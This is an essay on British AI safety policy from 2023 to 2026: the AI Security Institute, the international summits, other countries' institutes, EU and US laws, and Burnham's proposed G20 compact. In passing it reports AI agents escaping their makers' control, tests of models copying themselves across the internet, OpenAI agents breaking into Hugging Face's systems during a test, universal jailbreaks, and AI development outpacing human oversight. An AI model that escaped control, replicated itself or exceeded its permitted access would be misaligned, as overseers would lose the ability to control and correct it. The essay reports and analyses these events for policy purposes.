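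In September, after reports of AI agents escaping their makers' control, Trump signed a further voluntary accord with leading companies. By December they had promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors before the end of the year, and to convene an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026)). The accord differs from the British approach because the companies choose and pay the auditors, whereas Hogarth had wanted government researchers to do the checking.

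### Institutes in five other countries

Between February 2024 and January 2025, five more countries announced institutes. Their governments have published different kinds of information about them, so the figures are hard to compare directly.

| Country | Date | Where it sits | Resources | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Government information-technology agency | Small secretariat | None |
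| Singapore | May 2024 | Centre at Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million pledged to the host centre in 2022 | None |
| Canada | November 2024 | Federal industry department | C$50 million over five years | None |
| South Korea | November 2024 | State electronics research institute | About 30 staff planned | None of its own, though a national AI law provides for it |
| India | January 2025 | Network of universities and research bodies | Part of the national AI programme | None |

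Canada's funding is C$10 million a year, or roughly US$7 million, which is close to the American figure and about a tenth of the British one. Neither Canada nor Singapore has many frontier developers to test, so a small budget may suit them, but it is too small for them to do what AISI does. India spread the work among existing institutions instead of building a single institute, and took up subjects such as Indian languages and local data that had little to do with the Taskforce's original mission.

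South Korea went further than Britain on legislation. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the government a legal basis for running a safety institute and places some duties on developers, both of which British ministers had decided against.

These institutes recruited mostly from universities and existing state laboratories. Canada could also draw on Yoshua Bengio's colleagues in Montreal. None of the five is known for hiring from the AI safety community on the scale that Britain did, probably mainly because most of the specialists lived in or near London and San Francisco.

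### A network that dropped "safety"

At Bletchley, Cuéllar described the British and American institutes as the first two in a planned global network. Raimondo announced the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. Her department and the State Department hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. The founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the European Union.

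The network's members ran joint tests on the same models, partly to find out whether they would get the same results. Small institutes benefit because they can borrow methods they could not afford to develop. But the network has no authority over companies or its own members. The United States was also leading it when Trump won the presidential election, two weeks before the first meeting.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then neither the British nor the American body called itself a safety institute. The new name describes the network's testing fairly accurately, and it allowed Trump's officials to stay in the group without using a term they had rejected at home.

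### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

At Seoul, the hosts added innovation and inclusivity to safety as the summit's official themes, but frontier risk remained important. Besides the companies' promise to publish safety policies, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping someone to build a chemical or biological weapon. This agreement was more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. China had joined that declaration but did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul.

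France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit and gave most of the programme to investment, work, culture and AI in the public interest. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the summit's declaration in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, told the delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and warned against heavy regulation. Britain had started the summit series but refused to sign this third declaration, partly because France had moved away from the subject Britain cared about. British officials objected that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

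India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit and emphasised development and poorer countries' access to the technology. More than eighty countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, this time including both the United States and China. A month earlier, Kratsios had told Congress that the US government would "continue to push back against global AI governance" at the UN, the G7 and elsewhere (Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*). The United States could still accept the declaration because it was voluntary and general.

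More governments took part as the subject widened, which was a gain for countries that had seen Bletchley as a rich nations' meeting. But catastrophic risk became only one topic among many. Bengio's scientific report, which keeps to risks and evidence, changed less than any other part of the process.

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, hopes to return to the original subject through a different forum, the G20 group of the world's largest economies. On 30 November 2026 he told MPs that he wanted the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on human control of AI at a summit in November 2027 (WSOC-TV (2026)). He will need to persuade Trump, or the compact will have to wait for later leaders, because Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

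### Binding rules by another route

The European Union began writing its AI Act in 2021, two years before Sunak took an interest. The first draft regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those later, and the release of ChatGPT made it urgent to decide how to regulate such models.

The final law has two levels of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is this powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's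 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Bletchley, several of the same companies had voluntarily agreed with the British government to accept similar tests.

Safety advocates shaped this part of the law but did not start it. The Future of Life Institute lobbied to include general-purpose AI well before ChatGPT appeared. The clearest influence came afterwards, when the Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice explaining how companies could comply. Bengio chaired the group on technical measures against systemic risk, and one of his vice-chairs was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had been DSIT's only specialist in the field in the spring of 2023. The EU therefore drew on people who had worked on Britain's policy, though it had copied little of the policy itself.

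In the United States, states passed AI safety laws that Congress did not. California's first attempt, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut down their models. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its official sponsors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill after heavy opposition from technology companies and investors, then asked a group of experts for advice. The group's leaders included Cuéllar, whose staff at Carnegie had helped with the Bletchley summit.

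Newsom signed a milder law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It made it compulsory for large developers in California to publish the kind of safety policy that companies had promised at Seoul. The summits helped make this practice normal enough for legislators to require it, although the idea did not originate in Britain.

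New York passed a similar law in December 2025, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has also legislated on frontier AI. Trump has tried to block state rules by executive order. Kratsios defended that order before Congress, arguing that differing state laws favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers to deal with them. In 2023, British critics made much the same argument against licensing.

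The evidence that the safety community influenced policy is better in California than in Britain, where tracing its influence means reconstructing private conversations in Downing Street. In California, organisations close to the community sponsored bills under their own names and argued for them in public. They did this without a sympathetic leader. Governor Newsom vetoed the stronger bill, and they came back with a version that passed.

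### British example or common alarm?

The Americans probably did not just copy the British institute, because the six days between the two announcements were too short a time to design a government body from scratch. The two governments may have coordinated in private. More importantly, both had heard the same warnings from companies, and Biden's order had been in preparation for months. The summit may have influenced the American institute's name and the date of its announcement.

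Other policies that appeared that autumn have separate origins too. Cuéllar thought the summit had "spurred" governments, and cited the executive order, a G7 code of conduct and a new UN panel of experts. But the G7 had begun its work in May, under Japan's leadership, before Sunak announced his summit. The American government had obtained voluntary promises from leading AI companies in July, a few weeks after Sunak reported obtaining his. Alarm about ChatGPT and briefings from the same few companies explain these policies better than British leadership does.

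The British example explains the later institutes much better. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and India could have given AI testing to a regulator, a standards agency or a university and called it almost anything. Within fifteen months of Bletchley, they had all chosen the label "AI Safety Institute", and most had joined or were about to join a network built around it. India, and to some extent Singapore, adopted the name more than the function.

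The series of summits is the most clearly British contribution, because each host took over from the last and no other government was planning such a meeting in June 2023. Recruitment from the safety community spread least, with only one senior appointment even in Washington. The next researcher hired there from a frontier developer to run the centre held the job for four days.

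## How well did the influence last in Britain after 2023?

After Rishi Sunak lost the general election of July 2024, Keir Starmer's Labour government inherited the AI Safety Institute. It could have closed the institute without asking Parliament, because Sunak had never given it a basis in law. Andy Burnham, also Labour, became prime minister two years later with little apparent interest in AI. The institute survived both changes, and by December 2026 it had more money and a much longer record of testing than when Sunak left office. But Labour had not passed the law on frontier AI that it had promised voters, and for a few weeks that autumn it was unclear whether American companies would keep showing Britain their newest models.

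### The institute under Labour

In August 2024 Starmer's ministers shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that Sunak's government had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying that their predecessors had not budgeted for them. They kept the institute. The cuts show that they were willing to drop Sunak's technology plans, but the institute cost far less, so keeping it does not prove that they valued it more than the computing projects.

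Starmer's own AI policy was mainly about growth. Matt Clifford, who had negotiated for Sunak before the Bletchley summit, drew up an action plan for Starmer in January 2025. Most of its 50 recommendations were about data centres, skills and the use of AI in public services. Clifford also advised ministers to keep supporting the institute.

A month later Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Officials said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. Politico noticed that the institute had also changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" on its website and removed references to unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare.

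In 2023 the UK government put both safety and security within the institute's scope, and the planned measurements included biased outputs. Labour therefore cut part of the original programme when it dropped the work on bias, which was the part closest to what trade unions and campaign groups had accused Sunak of neglecting.

Some observers thought Britain was also backing away from catastrophic risk. Transformer argued the opposite. It saw the new name mostly as an attempt to please Donald Trump, who had returned to office the month before, but thought the institute could now address the worst dangers without also doing work on bias that Republicans would never support. Ian Hogarth, still the institute's chair, said he and his colleagues continued to take seriously the problem of keeping control of very capable systems. Kyle wrote in a letter to Parliament that risks might come from the models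 themselves as well as from people who misused them.

The institute's later work supports Hogarth. The AI Security Institute lists autonomous systems among its priorities, alongside cyber risks, chemical and biological risks and criminal misuse. In December 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covering two years of tests, including whether models could copy themselves across the internet. In controlled conditions, their success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% over those two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The researchers added that no model had yet tried to copy itself unprompted, and that models would probably still fail in the real world, where they struggled to obtain new computers and keep access to them.

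The testers also found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus when they used AI as when they used the internet alone. Companies' safeguards had improved, but the testers still found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the safeguards, for every system they examined. Hogarth's team had mostly given demonstrations in 2023, but two years later it could say how fast particular dangers were growing.

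### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to a limited group of users, including the institute. The testers had built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Mythos was the first model to complete it, according to the campaign group PauseAI.

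Within weeks, the technology secretary and the security minister reported the institute's finding in an open letter to business leaders. They wrote that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, and told companies how to protect themselves (Wiggin's *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses*). The test changed what the government told the public, but it did not change what happened to the model, because Anthropic had already chosen to limit its release.

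### Money and leadership

Ministers gave the institute an extra £120 million in October 2026. In November's Budget they added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), which announced the £500 million, does not separate the money for testing from the rest, so it is a poor guide to the institute's own budget. Even so, giving the institute new money twice in one autumn shows that ministers were not neglecting it.

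The government abolished the department that ran the institute that summer, but the institute survived. Its leadership was less stable. Adam Beaumont, formerly of GCHQ, was still interim director in May. According to the AI Security Institute, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, so one of Hogarth's original recruits from the safety community held a post in Downing Street under Labour.

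Henry de Zoete, Sunak's former AI adviser, was the director by early September. His appointment under Labour suggests that neither party treated the institute as belonging to the other.

MPs were less pleased with de Zoete. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to him asking for an urgent meeting. It had first asked in July, and the institute had taken until that week to confirm the request. Select committees can summon witnesses and embarrass ministers, but no law set out the institute's duties, so they had no statutory report to examine and no agreed standard for judging the institute.

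### The law that Labour promised

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election went further than Sunak had been willing to go, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's plans for the parliamentary session, the new Labour government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation but did not announce a bill.

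In February 2025, Kyle told The Times that the companies' voluntary agreements on testing would become mandatory and that he was confident Trump would not object. The same month, The Guardian reported that ministers were delaying the bill, partly to stay close to the new American administration. In June, it reported that Kyle wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, which would take at least another year. A narrow measure on a few developers therefore had to wait for agreement on copyright, a much harder issue that bitterly divided technology companies and the creative industries.

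By July a minister was defending the use of existing regulators, much as Sunak's white paper had. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging bill and a single AI regulator.

Pressure for a law also came from campaigners and parliamentarians. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, put forward a bill drafted by the campaign group Control AI, which had lobbied MPs and peers individually since the summit. By December 2025, more than a hundred of them had backed the group's call for binding rules. The results of this campaign are easier to trace than those of the private meetings that influenced Sunak, because its supporters put their names to it. But backbench bills seldom become law without the government's help.

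Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, published by UK Parliament, followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. She also asked what companies had to report after such an incident and whether their tests before release were good enough.

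*Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, by oliritchie, makes the best argument for acting in 2026 rather than 2024. In 2024, he wrote, the case for a law depended heavily on what future models might do, since the best systems could only just search the web by themselves. By 2026, Mythos had found thousands of unknown security flaws, and the chancellor was telling banks to prepare for a major incident. Sunak had refused to legislate because, he said, nobody yet understood the technology well enough, but that reason became weaker as his institute completed more tests.

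The government did have a related bill before Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. After hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, Burnham promised an amendment on 30 November. It would commit the government to reviewing whether its own services should come under the new rules.

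This falls some way short of Labour's manifesto promise to regulate the developers of the most powerful models. The bill regulates organisations that might be attacked, and even for the attacked department, the amendment provides only for a review and imposes no duty. By December 2026, more than two years after the election, a developer could still release a frontier model in Britain without letting the institute see it.

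### Access to models

In June 2023, the AI companies promised the Taskforce early access to their models, but Sunak did not say at the time how early or complete that access would be. Officials and companies spent much of 2024 working that out.

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that the companies wanted to know more about what the institute was testing, how long it would take and what would happen to the results. Hogarth announced the same month that testing of unreleased models had begun. This may have been true only of Google DeepMind, which Politico reported in April was the only company to have allowed anything close to testing before release. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had urged the Taskforce to focus almost entirely on evaluations, now called such testing a nice idea that was very hard to carry out. Nick Clegg said that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute and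 that companies could not meet separate demands in every country.

Access then improved. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and the British and American institutes published joint tests of an upgraded version in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release over its first three years. The companies therefore mostly kept their promise, though more slowly than Sunak's announcement had suggested.

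The influence came under strain in September 2026. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute, and Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about it in the Commons. The prime minister acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The institute wrote that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

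On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more generally. The Indian Express reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list the others or say whether they included Mythos 5.1.

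Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is exactly the time between Politico's article and a Telegraph report that access was back, so the real gap may have been longer. Explaining the cause, Narayan said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" could not assume that any arrangement was permanent.

The Bletchley statement had left the testing of most frontier models mainly to the United States, and in September 2026 the White House apparently acted on that basis. The episode showed that Britain needed the US government's support as well as the companies' goodwill, because Anthropic and OpenAI could have been willing to cooperate and still have followed their own government's wishes.

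A British law would have helped less than its supporters might hope. It could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, suggested in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that transparency be a condition of operating there. But a law could hardly force an American company, against the wishes of the White House, to hand over a model it was not yet selling in Britain. It would still give ministers something to bargain with, which they currently lack.

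Cavanaugh and Camilleri wanted the institute to depend less on early access to models. They suggested it could set the technical requirements for British firms that test AI, using its free software, Inspect, which several other national institutes already use. It could also study how to verify what AI developers are doing and trace what AI agents do. They thought Britain would be a credible host for this work because it is not one of the AI superpowers. They also warned against overloading the technical staff, whom they considered the institute's most important asset. Their plan would make the institute more secure, but certification would not replace testing unreleased frontier models, which is what Hogarth had set it up to do.

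### How Burnham came to the subject

A week after becoming prime minister in July 2026, Burnham posted a video with the caption "Can AI build a train?" People in the technology industry mocked it. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico investigation, Burnham later admitted he had needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister. One official had the impression that he did not care about AI at all when he took office.

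Burnham's interest grew before the events of late November. On 22 September, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he would use Britain's year leading the G20 to seek a global AI agreement, presenting the country as an honest broker. The idea may not have been his, since Liz Kendall, technology secretary until the summer, told Politico that the government had discussed putting AI at the centre of the G20 presidency before he took over.

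The attack on the DWP came in the last full week of November and forced some services offline. Burnham thought its speed and nature showed the use of AI tools, though investigators had not identified the attackers. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* noted that he gave no breakdown of these reports. A rise in reports could partly reflect more organisations looking for signs of AI.

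On Saturday 28 November the prime minister phoned Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. On the Monday he told the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question prime ministers on general policy, that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, ordered a review of every department's cyber defences and published a letter from the institute.

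### The institute's letter

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a four-page letter from the institute's two directors dated 29 November, is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable one, which then builds the next. The directors said this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were "highly uncertain" but believed AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They saw "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

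They supported this with figures from the companies, which the Russian business magazine Inc. Russia set out in some detail:

- In August 2026 Claude models did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.
- The average OpenAI researcher directed AI agents doing almost six working days' worth of tasks every day, up from about half a working day at the start of the year.
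- By September, OpenAI's use of agents would have cost about twice as much at its public prices as it paid its researchers in salaries, leaving out shares.

Neither company had reported fully automating the development of new models, but the directors thought partial automation was dangerous too. If AI agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, a company will have to use other AI systems to check the work. Errors that those systems miss can affect the next generation of models, including the ones that do the checking.

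They also worried about secrecy. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. A government that tests models only just before release would learn about their most important abilities late. This is a weakness in the arrangement Sunak negotiated, which assumed that the danger began when a model went on sale.

The directors also gave reasons for doubt. Shortages of computing power and new training data, and the models' poor judgement of ambiguous results, could slow progress, and much of the evidence came from the developers' own assessments. Anthropic and OpenAI benefit if investors believe that their models speed up research, so the figures need outside checking. Still, the institute had three years of its own tests to compare them with. ITPro reported that, in those tests, the length of cyber tasks that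 models could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, then in under five months by February 2026, and faster still with the strongest models since.

The *National AI Strategy* mentioned uncontrolled AI as a long-term risk. Five years later, the government's own experts were telling the prime minister that AI development could speed up sharply in 2027.

### What moved Burnham and what moved Sunak

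Tom Ough of UnHerd thought that only the attack and the letter had got Burnham "truly exercised" about AI, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. The order of events makes the letter an unlikely cause. A source told Politico that Burnham had received a briefing on growing threats to encryption before the attack, and afterwards asked the institute to write down its strongest concerns in time for his appearance before MPs. He already wanted to speak about the danger before the letter was written, and it gave him an authority to quote.

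The attack is a more likely cause. The same source said it convinced Burnham that matters had become serious. But his allies denied that any single event had changed his mind. They pointed to the people who had pressed him on the subject, including several ministers, intelligence officials, the leaders of Canada and France, and King Charles, who was holding meetings on AI with technology companies at Buckingham Palace. Some officials said, more cynically, that he needed an announcement for a 90-minute hearing. That can explain the timing at most, because he had spoken about a G20 agreement two months earlier.

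| | Sunak, 2023 | Burnham, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in office | About seven months | Four months |
| Main sources of warning | Heads of AI companies, scientists, de Zoete | Officials, ministers, foreign leaders, the King |
| Triggering event | Release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Attack on the DWP |
| Expertise in government | One specialist in DSIT | An institute with about 100 staff |
| Danger he stressed | Misuse and loss of control | AI that improves itself without human control |
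| Response | Taskforce, institute and summit | Cabinet committee and a G20 compact |
| New law on developers | None | None by December |

The largest difference is who did the persuading. Sunak heard about the risks from companies building the technology, when his officials could not check their claims. ACOBA found that he had met Anthropic only once as prime minister, at the May 2023 roundtable, apart from possible encounters at large events. Burnham could ask his own civil servants, and he spoke to Amodei and Hassabis only after the attack.

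However, the institute was still linked to the earlier effort to persuade the government. De Zoete, who had arranged the companies' briefing for Sunak's government, signed the letter to Burnham, which relied on figures from the same two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies are exaggerating, the institute would be repeating their exaggeration with a government's authority, and its own test results are the best protection against that.

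This is stronger evidence of the safety community's lasting influence than anything in 2023. Sunak was already interested in technology. Burnham was not, but he had access to a testing body that the community had helped to staff and direct. Even so, the institute could not control when ministers listened to its warnings. Burnham paid it little public attention in his first four months, until hackers disabled part of the state that millions of people depend on.

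### The Manchester Compact

Burnham hopes to have the compact agreed at the G20 summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. He proposed four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how companies manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes such as science and medicine.

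Burnham's principles go beyond the Bletchley Declaration in some respects. In the Declaration, governments only encouraged developers to be open, whereas his third principle calls for checks by outsiders. He also put human control first, while the Declaration referred mildly to "issues of control". But the principles are one politician's proposal, while 28 countries agreed to the Declaration. enikos.gr reported that Burnham's team drew them up hurriedly over the weekend before the hearing. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said they still needed a lot of work.

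The timetable is also a problem, because Burnham himself told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards. The institute was due to publish proposals for technical standards before he took over the G20 from Trump at a summit in Miami in December. The standards would be voluntary and would cover the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. Andrew Strait, who had criticised the term "frontier model" in 2023 and later led the institute's work on societal resilience until August 2026, told Politico that fully developed standards would take years.

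Jonathan Black, who had represented Sunak in the Bletchley negotiations, expected only something very general in Miami, such as a speech, with detailed talks to follow in 2027. Others in government expected standards that companies could largely supervise themselves, followed by a formal international agreement if neither the US nor the Chinese government blocked it. A Labour MP called the British approach a mess and said that neither government knew what Britain wanted.

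Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) is more hopeful about Britain's chance to lead on preventing loss of control, but also concludes that Britain needs the United States and China. Sunak was able to invite China to a new meeting where he chose the guests and the subject. Burnham has to work in a forum where every member has a say and there are many other issues to discuss, though an agreement there would carry more weight.

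The companies may be more helpful than in 2023. On the day Burnham spoke, Amodei asked the United States Congress to let the government halt development of models too powerful to contain, and to stop companies using their latest models to build the next ones for 60 to 90 days. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that there should be limits on how far superintelligence surpasses people (The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*). These proposals went much further than the voluntary testing the same companies offered Sunak. They were mostly addressed to Washington, which holds the legal power over these firms.

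### What became of the 2023 predictions

In July 2023 a commenter under Zvi Mowshowitz's post on the Taskforce predicted, correctly almost to the month, that Sunak would be gone in about a year. The same person expected Labour to shift its attention from extinction to the offence and unemployment that AI might cause. Labour instead dropped bias from the institute's work and kept loss of control. The prediction fits Labour's prime ministers better than the institute, since Starmer was mainly interested in growth and Burnham turned first to trains. For about two years, nobody in Downing Street spoke about catastrophic risk as Sunak had.

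Albert Sanchez-Graells had suggested a different reason to expect the policy to fade, that it was too closely tied to Sunak's hopes of re-election. The policy lasted because AI safety was of so little use in the election campaign that Labour had nothing to gain from dropping it, and because ministers could use the institute's technical work.

Mowshowitz believed there would be only one chance, but this was never directly tested because the Taskforce did not fail. A reader who disagreed with him expected governments to try again as circumstances changed, and that prediction has been more accurate so far. Burnham's plan is a second effort by a different party, with a new international meeting and the prime minister in charge. Mowshowitz also suspected that a second effort would exist in name only, and nobody can rule that out before the Manchester meeting.

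Matthew Barnett expected governments to regulate AI by default and to respond more strongly as it became more powerful. British ministers did become more worried as the models improved, but Harrison Durland, who feared delay and dilution, was much closer to right about the law. Labour promised binding rules, then postponed them and widened their scope. It had still not introduced them when the dangers it had cited became visible.

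In 2023 one writer feared that politicians would look foolish by 2028 for having warned about AI too early. That date is still a year away, but in December 2026 few of Sunak's critics were saying he had warned too early. They were more likely to complain that a prime minister had taken too long, as Ough did of Burnham.
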